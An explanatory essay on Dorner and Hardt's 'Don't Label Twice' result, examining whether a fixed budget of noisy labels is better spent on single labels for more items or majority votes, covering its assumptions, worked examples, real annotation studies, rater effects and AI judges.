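# Don't Label Twice: Dorner and Hardt on comparing classifiers with a fixed labelling budget

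## The question: how to spend a fixed number of imperfect labels

When the budget covers a fixed number of labels and annotators make mistakes, the most reliable way to find the better of two binary classifiers is to label as many items as possible, once each. Collecting several labels per item and keeping the majority answer gives cleaner labels, but it raises the chance of picking the wrong classifier for the same budget.

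Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Don't Label Twice*, for large enough budgets and under certain assumptions. Both worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Dorner as a doctoral researcher and Hardt as a director. They posted a preprint in February 2024, presented a shorter version at a workshop that spring, and published the full paper in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. They released revised versions in October 2024 and April 2026.

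A binary classifier is a program that sorts items into two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Its true accuracy is the share of correct answers it would give over the whole population of items it might be given. Nobody can measure this directly, so developers draw a sample of items, label each with the answer they take to be correct, and count how often the classifier's answer matches the label. The labelled sample is the test set, its labels are the test labels, and the share of matches is the test accuracy. A benchmark is a test set that many developers share to rank their systems.

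Test accuracy can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. The sample may happen to contain too many items that the worse classifier gets right, and some test labels may be wrong because human labellers make mistakes.

### Voting on test labels

The usual remedy for wrong labels is to ask several people and keep the majority answer. The classic case is ImageNet, the photo collection behind the best-known competition in image recognition. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled it through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook that Hardt co-wrote. The competition's organisers explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that one worker per image was not enough because workers make mistakes, some ignore the instructions, and they disagree over fine distinctions. Several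 workers therefore judged whether each image showed the object, and an image counted only if it won a "convincing majority". The number of votes varied by category, so a Burmese cat might take five workers and a plain cat far fewer. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors.

MultiNLI, or MNLI, is a benchmark for language understanding. A system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair, one worker wrote the second sentence to fit an intended answer (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Four more workers then labelled each of the 20,000 test pairs and another 20,000 that developers use for tuning, and any answer with at least three of the five votes became the "gold label". The 392,702 training pairs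 got no such check. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of the checked pairs, and individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, though this second figure is slightly inflated because every label had a vote in the gold label. The procedure came from an older corpus, SNLI, which has five labels for about a tenth of its pairs (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015).

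Dorner and Hardt also point to a competition on detecting toxic comments run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The competition used about two million comments from a defunct commenting platform, according to the website of Perspective API, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists two test sets of 97,320 comments each and a field for how many people rated each comment's toxicity.

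Their most recent examples are safety tests of chatbots. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers collected roughly 2,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and had raters score the replies on a five-point scale. Dorner and Hardt count this among the evaluations that aggregate labels. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) is a simpler case with two classes, in which three trained annotators marked each of 3,000 replies as unsafe or not. All three agreed on 92% of the replies, and the majority decided the rest. Safety tests like these differ from the other examples in that annotators judge each system's own reply, so two systems do not share a test label.

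The habit is weaker outside benchmarks, or at least harder to see. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) looked at 200 papers that applied machine learning, of which 45 involved original human labelling. Eight of those 45 used one labeller per item, six used two or three, and 31 did not give enough information to tell.

The advice for test sets, though, has long been to label them more carefully than training data. Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019, recommended labelling test data in a separate process that relies on more expensive experts. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, argued against routinely relabelling training data but made an exception for test sets, where "high accuracy is paramount". This view is still current. *SynthAVE* (2026) ranks labels as gold (checked by experts), silver (typically a consensus of several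 annotators) and bronze (produced by rules of thumb or weak models), and warns that even low error rates in test labels can change how models rank.

The warning is fair, but it omits that with a fixed budget, each extra label for one item leaves one fewer for the others.

### The model

Dorner and Hardt model that trade-off with two classifiers whose true accuracies differ by a margin ε. The designer of the test set knows nothing about either classifier and has a budget of k labels. She chooses an odd number m of labels per item, so that no vote can tie, and draws n = k/m items independently from the population. For each item, she asks m annotators picked at random from a large pool. Each annotator answers correctly with probability q, the label accuracy, which is above one half and, in the simplest version, the same for every item. The annotators' errors are independent. The majority answer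 becomes the test label, and the classifier with the higher test accuracy is judged the better one.

With 3,000 labels, she can label 3,000 items once each (single labelling), or label 1,000 items three times each or 600 items five times each (repeated labelling). In the model, only labels count against the budget.

Items on which the two classifiers give the same answer cannot affect the result, since both score a point or neither does. Dorner and Hardt therefore define a gap indicator, G, for each item. It is +1 if only the better classifier matches the test label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two agree. The better classifier wins exactly when the values of G over the whole test set add up to more than zero, so a tie counts as a failure. The designer has to choose the m that makes a positive total most likely.

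What she gets for the extra labels is easy to work out for m = 3. The majority is right if all three labels are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The sum is the majority accuracy:

M_3(q) = 3q² − 2q³

At q = 0.75 this comes to 0.844, so three labels, at three times the price of one, raise the accuracy of a test label from 75% to 84.4%. For larger m, *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes with more right labels than wrong ones. The table shows what a budget of 3,000 labels buys at different levels of label accuracy.

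| One label each (3,000 items) | Majority of three (1,000 items) | Majority of five (600 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Voting helps little when annotators are close to guessing, because a majority of near-guesses is still nearly a guess. It also adds few percentage points when annotators are almost always right. With three labels, the gain peaks at just under ten percentage points, when q is about 0.79. Further labels add less. At 75% accuracy, the second and third labels together add 9.4 points, while the fourth and fifth add only 5.3.

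All of this assumes that each item has a correct label, but in many of these tasks, especially toxicity, there is no fact to look up. Dorner and Hardt define the true label as the one that a majority would choose if the entire pool of annotators voted on the item. If 70% of the pool would call a comment toxic, then its true label in their model is toxic, even if an expert disagrees, and a randomly chosen annotator labels it correctly with probability 0.7.

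### Training is a different problem

The classifiers in the model are already trained, and the labels are used only to compare them. Most earlier research on repeated labelling was about training data, where a wrong label can do a different kind of damage because the classifier may learn the error. The findings on repeated labelling for training are mixed.

Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped labels at random to imitate careless annotators, and trained decision trees on the result. Repeated labelling improved the trees in some conditions but not others, and was more likely to help when the labels were noisier. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), an extended version of the study, includes examples of both outcomes from a mushroom dataset. When labels were 60% accurate, ten labels per item produced better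 trees than one label each on ten times as many items. When labels were 80% accurate, labelling new items worked better than adding labels to a fixed set of 50. Repeated labelling also compared more favourably when items cost more to obtain.

Lin and colleagues tried to explain when relabelling beats labelling new examples. One factor is how flexible the learner is. Suppose it must learn who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages. If it can only choose a cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely move the cut-off, and new examples near 65 help more than repeat labels. If it can divide the ages in any way, it will fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. The experiments supported this. On 12 real datasets with simulated workers who were right 55% of the time, relabelling did better only on the five with 100 or more features, where even a simple linear classifier is very flexible.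 The budget also mattered. With decision trees and 75% accurate workers, relabelling did better on small budgets, but single labelling overtook it at around 60,000 labels.

The effect of worker accuracy on the value of relabelling is less clear. Lin and colleagues found relabelling most useful when workers were moderately accurate. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to images of handwritten digits and found that relabelling kept becoming more valuable as the noise increased.

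These experiments relied mainly on artificial noise. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used labels from real annotators on four language tasks, with three models of very different sizes. They fixed the budget at 12,000 labels and compared 12,000 training items labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times. Single labelling won every time, and majority voting came last of all the methods they tried. Single labelling averaged 81.5 on detecting offensive language and 58.7 on MultiNLI, against 80.4 and 56.9 for triple labelling. They also tried labelling 10,000 items once, training a model, and using the remaining 2,000 labels for second and third opinions on the 1,000 items whose labels looked most suspect. This beat majority voting on every item, which suggests that second opinions can help in training if they go to the right items.

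There is also a theoretical case for majority labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compared learning from aggregated labels with learning from all the individual ones. Using every label is faster if the learner has an accurate model of how annotators produce them, but using aggregated labels is more robust if it doesn't.

Cheng and Duchi (2025) went further in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, which Dorner and Hardt cite in their 2026 revision. A learning algorithm can seldom minimise the error rate directly, because most small adjustments to a classifier leave the rate unchanged. It instead minimises a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, in the hope that this also lowers the error rate. Cheng and Duchi show that with raw labels this can fail however much data there is. For example, when an algorithm learns to rank three or more options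 from one pairwise comparison per training example, no convex surrogate (the kind that algorithms can minimise dependably) is guaranteed to lead to the right ranking. With at least as many comparisons per example as there are options, an ordinary squared-error loss on the combined comparisons is enough. For classification, they prove that majority labels make a wide range of surrogates work as the number of votes per item grows. They also prove that aggregation can still lead to the best classifier in cases where the learner's assumptions are slightly wrong and standard methods miss it.

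This advantage of voting does not carry over to Dorner and Hardt's problem. The guarantees mostly describe the limit of unlimited data, so they don't show whether a second label is worth more than a label for a new item. They also depend on how a surrogate loss affects training, while comparing finished classifiers involves only counting how often their predictions match the labels.

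## What the theorem assumes and where it fails

Dorner and Hardt prove their theorem both for the simplest version of the model, in which every label is equally likely to be correct, and for a general version, in which label accuracy can vary between items and depend on which classifier is right. The general version requires two formal assumptions. The set-up also assumes that annotators are right more often than not, new items cost nothing, there are two classes, every item gets the same number of labels, and the aim is to rank the classifiers.

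### Labels that favour the worse classifier

When the two classifiers disagree on an item, exactly one of them is right. Let q_b be the label accuracy on items that only the better classifier gets right, and q_w the label accuracy on items that only the worse one gets right. Assumption 1 is that q_b is at least as high as q_w.

Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 12% of items and the worse one alone on 8%, so the true margin is four percentage points. Labels are 70% accurate on the first group and 90% accurate on the second. A correct label gives the point to the classifier that is right, and a wrong label gives it to the other. With one label per item, the gap indicator G therefore averages

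0.12 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) − 0.08 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = −0.016

The worse classifier scores higher, and a larger test set only makes this wrong ranking more certain. Majority voting corrects the ranking with enough labels per example, because voting can improve labels that are 70% accurate more than labels that are 90% accurate.

| Labels per item | Accuracy where only the better classifier is right | Accuracy where only the worse one is right | Average of G |
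|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 90.0% | −0.016 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 97.2% | −0.007 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 99.1% | +0.002 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 99.7% | +0.010 |

Collecting more labels per item can correct this, but only with a large test set. With five labels per item, the better classifier would need about 540,000 labels in total to win 95% of the time. With seven per item, it would need about 36,000, and with perfect labels, about 340.

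Single labelling remains the better choice when the assumption is only slightly broken. As a test set grows, the expected lead of the better classifier grows in proportion to the number of items, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Three labels per item leave a third as many items, so when the margin is small, voting is better only if it raises the average of G by a factor of more than √3, or about 1.73. In the example, with q_w held at 0.9, single labels favour the worse classifier when q_b is below about 0.77. Between 0.77 and 0.83 they favour the better one, but voting does so more reliably. Above 0.83 single labelling is more reliable, even while q_b is still below q_w.

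This fits a numerical search in which Dorner and Hardt compared single and repeated labelling over a grid of settings. Single labelling still won in two thirds of the settings where q_w was higher than q_b. But the search weighted every point on the grid equally, so that fraction doesn't estimate how often single labelling would win in practice.

That depends on which classifiers share the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. An algorithm flagged suspicious items, and five Mechanical Turk workers checked each one, or a sample where there were too many. The researchers then compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photos whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked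 first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

This reversal is partly unavoidable, since no classifier can match both the wrong label and the corrected one. The choice of photos also favored ResNet-18, because a photo entered the comparison only if a related network, ResNet-50, flagged its label as doubtful and the workers preferred the label that ResNet-50 suggested. Still, Northcutt and colleagues found the same pattern among 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and larger networks are plausibly better at learning the annotators' habits, including bad ones.

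Whether this breaks Assumption 1 depends on which classifier is actually better. If the large one is better, wrong labels are concentrated on items that only the small one gets right. That lowers q_w, so the assumption holds and the errors only exaggerate a correct ranking. If the small one is better, the same errors lower q_b and help the worse classifier. On ImageNet as it stands, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged. But when Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled photos until mislabelled ones made up 9% of the set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Larger networks generally still scored higher on the original labels.

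The risk is probably greatest among strong classifiers, whose differences in accuracy are small compared with the label errors. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on ImageNet's original labels with their accuracy on a new, more careful set. The two rose together for the weaker half of the models but were less closely related for the stronger half. Several of the stronger models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did.

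This evidence does not straightforwardly support voting, because ImageNet's original labels had already passed a majority vote, and voting had missed the errors that remained. Northcutt and colleagues do recommend spending more on test labels, but they would direct the extra checks to items an algorithm has flagged.

### Uneven difficulty

Some items are harder to label than others, which usually weakens the case for voting. If label accuracy is 55% on half the items and 95% on the other half, single labels are 75% accurate on average and a majority vote of three is 78.4% accurate. If label accuracy were 75% on every item, the vote would be 84.4% accurate. The gain is smaller when difficulty varies because voting improves accuracy only slightly on the hard items, and the easy items have little room for improvement.

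Uneven difficulty among items can help voting if the total accuracy loss it causes is larger for the items that only the worse classifier gets right than for the items that only the better one gets right. Assumption 2 rules this out. The total loss for each group is the accuracy voting would have if all items in the group were equally hard, minus the accuracy voting actually has, summed over the items.

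The earlier example shows why if we keep the 12% and 8% but make the labels 75% accurate on average in both groups. Single labelling then gives an average G of 0.020, so a vote of three has to reach about 0.035 to break even. In the table, "uneven" means the half-and-half mix of 55% and 95% accuracy.

| Where difficulty is uneven | Average of G with a vote of three |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.028 |
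| In both groups | 0.023 |
| Only where the better classifier alone is right | 0.013 |
| Only where the worse classifier alone is right | 0.037 |

The last case is the only one that breaks the assumption and the only one where voting does better. There, voting removes errors from the labels that should count in favour of the better classifier but leaves many among those that should count in favour of the worse one.

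Dorner and Hardt consider violations of either assumption unusual, and say that single labels can often still be preferable when they occur. This seems fair for uneven difficulty, since there is no obvious reason for the last pattern to arise regularly. But a test set's designer cannot check either assumption in advance, because she does not know which classifiers people will compare.

### When most annotators are wrong

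The theorem also requires annotators to be right more often than not on every item. Dorner and Hardt define the true label by majority, so this condition excludes only exact ties. It is more restrictive when the true label comes from another source, such as a biopsy or a legal definition.

Majority voting removes errors that differ between annotators, but it reinforces errors that most of them share. If 60% of annotators are misled by the same feature of an item, one label is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32% of the time. A vote of the entire pool would always be wrong.

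Single labelling doesn't solve this either, but it does less damage. Suppose labels are 90% accurate on four fifths of the items and 40% accurate on the rest, with the misleading items spread evenly between the two classifiers. Single labels are then 80% accurate on average. A vote of three raises that to 84.8%, compared with 89.6% if labels were 80% accurate on every item. A few misleading items therefore further weaken the case for voting.

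Individual labels may also carry little signal for a vote to amplify. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, repeated the five-person votes on the flagged items from nine of Northcutt and colleagues' ten test sets. They measured how well the old and new majorities agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Newsgroup posts, Amazon reviews and film reviews all scored between 0.07 and 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two votes agreed on 59% of the film reviews, when chance alone would have produced 56%. The six image sets scored between 0.38 and 0.58.

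An algorithm had picked out these items as suspicious, so the scores do not describe the test sets as a whole. Wong and colleagues also tried more experienced workers on about 100 items from each set, and reliability rose in all nine, from 0.07 to 0.64 for Amazon reviews. They concluded that voting cannot replace careful data collection.

The theorem is compatible with this, because it compares ways of spending money on equally good labels and doesn't address paying more for better ones. When the margin is small, the number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of 2q − 1, so one label from an annotator who is 80% accurate is as useful as nine from annotators who are 60% accurate.

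Dorner and Hardt advise designers to start by collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, then adjust the instructions and the choice of annotators until the typical label reflects the intended task. Their April 2026 revision adds a distinction between noisy and biased labels. The same distinction matters for AI judges, language models that stand in for human annotators. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises the common assumption that these judges' errors cancel out with enough data, and proposes a statistical model to correct for them.

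### The cost of new items

Treating items as free is reasonable for comments or photos that anyone can collect by the million, but many items need work before they can be labelled. Ipeirotis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two web pages describe the same product, which requires first extracting the product details from both pages.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let c be the cost of obtaining one item, measured in labels. An item with one label then costs 1 + c, and an item with three costs 3 + c. When the margin is small and label accuracy is uniform, the reliability of a comparison depends on the number of items times the square of the average G. A vote of three multiplies that average by 1 + 2q(1 − q), so the two strategies break even when

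(1 + 2q(1 − q))² = (3 + c) / (1 + c)

At q = 0.75 the left side is 1.89, which gives c ≈ 1.25. Three labels per item therefore beat one if obtaining an item costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label. This threshold is 0.6 when annotators are close to guessing and about 4 when they are 90% accurate, because voting improves accurate labels less. If q is 0.75 and an item costs as much as five labels, five labels per item is best.

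These thresholds are low. A medical scan or a hand-prepared transcript could easily cost more than one or two labels, and for a rare disease there may be no more patients to add. Dorner and Hardt list the cost of unlabelled data as an exception to their advice. It is probably the exception that designers will meet most often, and the easiest to check.

### Ranking classifiers and measuring them

Single labels can put two classifiers in the right order while giving a poor idea of how good either one is. Suppose their true accuracies are 80% and 70%, and labels are 75% accurate regardless of which classifier is right. The first classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

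0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

The same calculation gives 60% for the second classifier. The ranking is still correct, but both scores are too low and the margin has shrunk from ten points to five. A majority vote of three labels would give 70.6% and 63.8%, which are closer but still too low.

In safety tests, the distortion can be in the opposite direction. If a chatbot gives unsafe replies 1% of the time and labels are 95% accurate, a test with one label per reply will give an unsafe rate of about 5.9%, mostly because annotators marked safe replies as unsafe. A majority vote of three labels per reply lowers this to 1.7%. Someone deciding whether the chatbot meets a fixed limit would have good reason to pay for the extra labels, or for another way to correct the figure.

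Correcting it requires an estimate of label accuracy, which single labels cannot provide. Labelling a sample of items twice can provide one if errors are independent and equally likely on every item. At 75% accuracy, for example, two labels should agree 62.5% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach to AI judges by including their rates of correct detections and false alarms in the estimate.

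Dorner and Hardt accept this limit and make an exception for anyone who needs a classifier's precise error rate. Hardt has also argued that the value of benchmarks is in their rankings. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while accuracy figures do not. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same pattern in image recognition, where models lost a lot of accuracy on new datasets but largely kept their order. This is a good reason to care about rankings in research, but it does not help a hospital or regulator that needs to know how often a system fails.

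### More than two classes, and labels bought only when needed

With more than two classes, two classifiers can disagree and both be wrong, which is impossible with only two classes. If one classifier calls a husky a wolf, the other calls it a malamute, and the annotator also says "malamute", the second classifier is counted as correct even though it is wrong. The result of the comparison then depends on how often annotators make each particular mistake and on which classifier makes the same one.

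The voting rule matters too. If five annotators split two, one, one and one, the leading answer has no majority. Dorner and Hardt think accepting such answers could provide enough extra information to make repeated labelling competitive in some cases, but they leave the question open.

Even a large gain in label accuracy does not by itself make repeated labelling the better use of a budget. Suppose annotators are right 40% of the time, and their wrong answers never match each other or a classifier's answer. The most common of five labels, with ties broken at random, is then right 71.5% of the time. But with a budget of 3,000 labels, labelling 3,000 items once gives 1,200 correct labels on average, while labelling 600 items five times gives only 429. Wrong labels give neither classifier a point here, so single labelling is still better. The difficult cases are those in which wrong labels concentrate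 on an answer that one of the classifiers also gives.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, with several classes and a common kind of label noise, the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest possible accuracy on clean ones. This does not imply that noisy labels will rank two imperfect classifiers correctly. In some tasks, there is no single right answer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label.

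The theorem also fixes the number of labels per item in advance. A thriftier designer could buy two labels and pay for a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same answer as a vote of three, since a third label cannot overturn two that agree. Two labels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average cost is

2 + 2q(1 − q)

labels per item, or 2.375 at q = 0.75. Dorner and Hardt suggest that such a strategy could make repeated labelling more competitive, though they do not analyse it.

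In the small-margin calculation, adding a third label only when the first two disagree is still worse than single labelling. At q = 0.75, each item provides 1.89 times as much information as an item with one label but uses 2.375 times as many labels on average, so each label provides about 80% as much information. This figure falls to 64% when annotators are 90% accurate, and approaches its maximum of 90% when they are close to guessing. If items also cost money, the strategy beats single labelling at q = 0.75 once an item costs more than about 0.54 times as much as a label, compared with 1.25 times for three labels on every item.

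### Are noisy labels "not a problem"?

Hardt's department has drawn a broader conclusion from the theorem. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' website, it says the work proves that noisy labels are "not a problem for reliable benchmarking". In its summary of Dorner and Hardt's paper, the department says only that one label per item works best for comparing the accuracy of two models.

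The theorem identifies the best way to spend a budget on noisy labels, but even the best way may be unreliable. If label errors favour the worse classifier strongly enough, a larger test set makes the wrong ranking more likely. If most annotators make the same mistake, neither more items nor more votes per item will remove it.

The department also points to ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet that its researchers built from a noisy web crawl, choosing images only by the text around them. Well-known image-recognition systems ranked in the same order on both datasets. This is encouraging evidence that rankings can hold when data is noisy, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that six systems were compared, and matching rankings of six systems on one pair of datasets cannot show that noise is harmless in general.

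Even when every assumption holds, noisy labels increase the number of items a designer needs. With a small margin and labels that are 75% accurate, she needs about four times as many items as with perfect labels. At 60% accuracy, she needs 25 times as many.

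## What studies of real annotation find, and how to build a test set

Dorner and Hardt's paper contains no experiment with human labels. The best outside evidence comes from researchers who collected several ratings per item and then drew smaller samples from them to see how different uses of a study's budget would have changed its results. Their recommendations range from one rating per item to a hundred, mainly because the researchers measured different things and some ignored the habits a rater carries from one item to the next.

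### Evidence for more items

The closest test comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark the errors in 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translations of 181 documents. Three translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese rated every document, and a formula turned their marks into scores.

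The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. Some had one rating for each of n documents, and others had two ratings for each of n/2 documents. For each design, they took the pairs of systems that differed significantly in one study and estimated the chance that a repeat would put every pair in the same order. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable in both language pairs.

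This suggests that the advantage of single labelling extends beyond two classifiers and right-or-wrong answers. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit raters with less training.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used untrained raters to check short descriptions, such as "lizard", of what a unit in an image-recognition network responds to. Nine Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 300 images, and about 13% of their labels were wrong. For most budgets, the best choice was two workers per image, or one if an image-recognition model supplied a first guess. The aim was to estimate a correlation accurately, and Dorner and Hardt's theorem offers no guarantee for that kind of task.

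*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) provides more indirect support. One experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. MMLU has an answer key, so repetition meant asking a model the same question again. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions until they ran out and then varying the wording of the prompt. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions. This shows the value of new items, but the experiment did not test annotators.

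### Measuring the spread of opinion

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can be the better use of a fixed budget. A later version appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 computational-linguistics conference.

Homan and colleagues knew of no dataset with enough ratings to test this directly, so they fitted statistical models to real datasets and simulated the remaining ratings. One dataset was a Stanford collection of 107,620 social media comments, each rated five times for toxicity on a five-point scale. They then compared two artificial classifiers, one that answered like the human raters and one that answered like a distorted version of them. They measured the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large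 if the two classifiers were equally good.

With 2,500 responses in total, the p-value fell as the number of responses per item rose. The main measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. When the researchers instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human mean, more items and fewer responses per item worked better.

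A small example shows why single labels can fail on mean absolute error. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic. One model predicts exactly 70%, and another predicts 100%. A single label is either "toxic" or "not toxic", so the first model's error is 0.3 or 0.7, and averages

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The second model's error averages only 0.30, so the worse model ranks first, and adding similar comments makes this wrong ranking more certain. With three labels per comment, the first model's error falls to 0.21 and the ranking is correct. In Dorner and Hardt's setup, the two models would tie on this comment because both predict the majority answer.

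The choice of score causes part of the problem. With single labels, squaring the errors before averaging gives 0.21 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, which ranks them correctly. One label per item can therefore be enough to rank models even on how well they predict the spread of opinion, though not to identify which comments divide people.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to five datasets with categories instead of numerical ratings. Adding responses per item again helped more than adding items, according to a summary in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). A total of 1,000 responses or fewer could be enough, with more than ten per item, and measures that depend on the whole spread of answers benefited most. *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google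 Research post by Korn and Welty (2026), describes the goal as benchmarks that capture "the nuance of human disagreement".

### When accuracy also seems to favour more labels

The 2026 follow-up is harder to reconcile with the theorem because its metrics include accuracy against the most common answer. It resampled real ratings from three datasets. In DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In D3code, people in 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. The third dataset is the Stanford toxicity collection.

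The table shows how many responses per item worked best at the smallest total budget that produced a significant difference. The worse model had 30% of its responses altered at random.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 40 per item (5,000 in total) | 100 per item (1,000 in total) |
| D3code | 100 per item (10,000 in total) | 100 per item (1,000 in total) |
| Stanford toxicity | 1 per item (2,500 in total) | 20 per item (1,000 in total) |

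For accuracy, only the toxicity data favoured single labels. But these simulations differ from Dorner and Hardt's problem because increasing the number of human responses per item changes the models as well as the labels. Each artificial model also answers more often, and its most common answer counts.

In a simplified version, each rater gives the majority answer 75% of the time. The better model answers as a rater would, while the worse one replaces 30% of its answers with coin flips and so is right 67.5% of the time. The gap between them is 7.5 percentage points when each answers once, and 9.4 points when each takes a majority vote over five answers. Five responses per item then provide more than six times as much information as one (measured as the squared average of G divided by its variance), at five times the price. If the models' answers stay fixed and only the labels go to a vote,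 five labels provide only about 2.5 times as much information as one, so single labelling is the better use of the budget.

The toxicity result is also imperfect evidence for single labels, because each comment had only five real ratings and drawing 40 responses mostly repeated the same few opinions. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the DICES raters, the results resembled those for toxicity. Riley and colleagues' experiment is closer to Dorner and Hardt's question because it kept the translations the same and changed the number of ratings.

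### Errors that one rater repeats

Homan and colleagues treat each response as if it came from a new person. In practice, one person often labels hundreds of items and brings the same habits to all of them, which creates a rater effect. If one classifier flags more comments as toxic than another, a strict annotator's labels will favour it on item after item, and giving that annotator more comments will not average the error out.

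When n items have m labels each and R raters share the work equally, the variance of the measured difference between two classifiers is roughly

item variance / n + label noise / (nm) + rater variance / R

Item variance measures how much the difference between the classifiers varies from item to item. Label noise is the error that changes with every label, and rater variance measures how far individual raters lean towards one classifier or the other. Only adding more raters can reduce rater variance.

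Suppose the item variance and label noise are both 1, the rater variance is 0.01, and the budget is 1,200 labels.

| Items | Labels per item | Raters | Variance (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 11.7 |
| 400 | 3 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 3 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 30 | 2.0 |

For any fixed number of raters, single labelling gives the lowest variance, because the split between items and labels affects only the first term. Three labels per item are much better than having one person label every item once, but the improvement comes from using three raters, who could also have labelled 400 different items each.

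Dorner and Hardt's model avoids the problem by drawing annotators at random from a large pool for every item. Real projects may not come close to this. Riley and colleagues note that many annotation platforms, including Mechanical Turk, do not by default limit how many items one person can rate.

Ignoring rater effects makes results look more certain than they are. When Pandita and colleagues tracked who had given each response in their simulation on DICES, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, with 5,000 responses and accuracy as the measure. On the toxicity data, where the same workers had rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 responses to 2,500.

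Assigning annotators carefully can remove some of the error that arises because some are harsher than others. In Riley and colleagues' German data, having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stability of the rankings, because a harsh translator was then harsh on all the systems. Classifiers that share test labels get this protection automatically. When annotators in a safety test judge each chatbot's own replies, the same person should judge all the chatbots' replies to a prompt to get the same protection.

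### AI judges as annotators

Rater effects matter especially for AI judges, since a project may use only one or two models to score everything. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 scores from nine judges. Most of the scores were for 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompts each. The judges favoured different systems, and no number of additional questions could remove that difference.

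Anand measured reliability as the share of variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between the systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, two judges scoring 30 questions reached the same reliability (0.75) as one judge scoring 77. With one judge, reliability could not reach 0.80 however many questions were scored.

Anand writes that adding a third judge helped more than doubling the number of questions. But the chance of ranking two neighbouring top-ten systems in the wrong order was 45–49% with one judge and barely changed with three.

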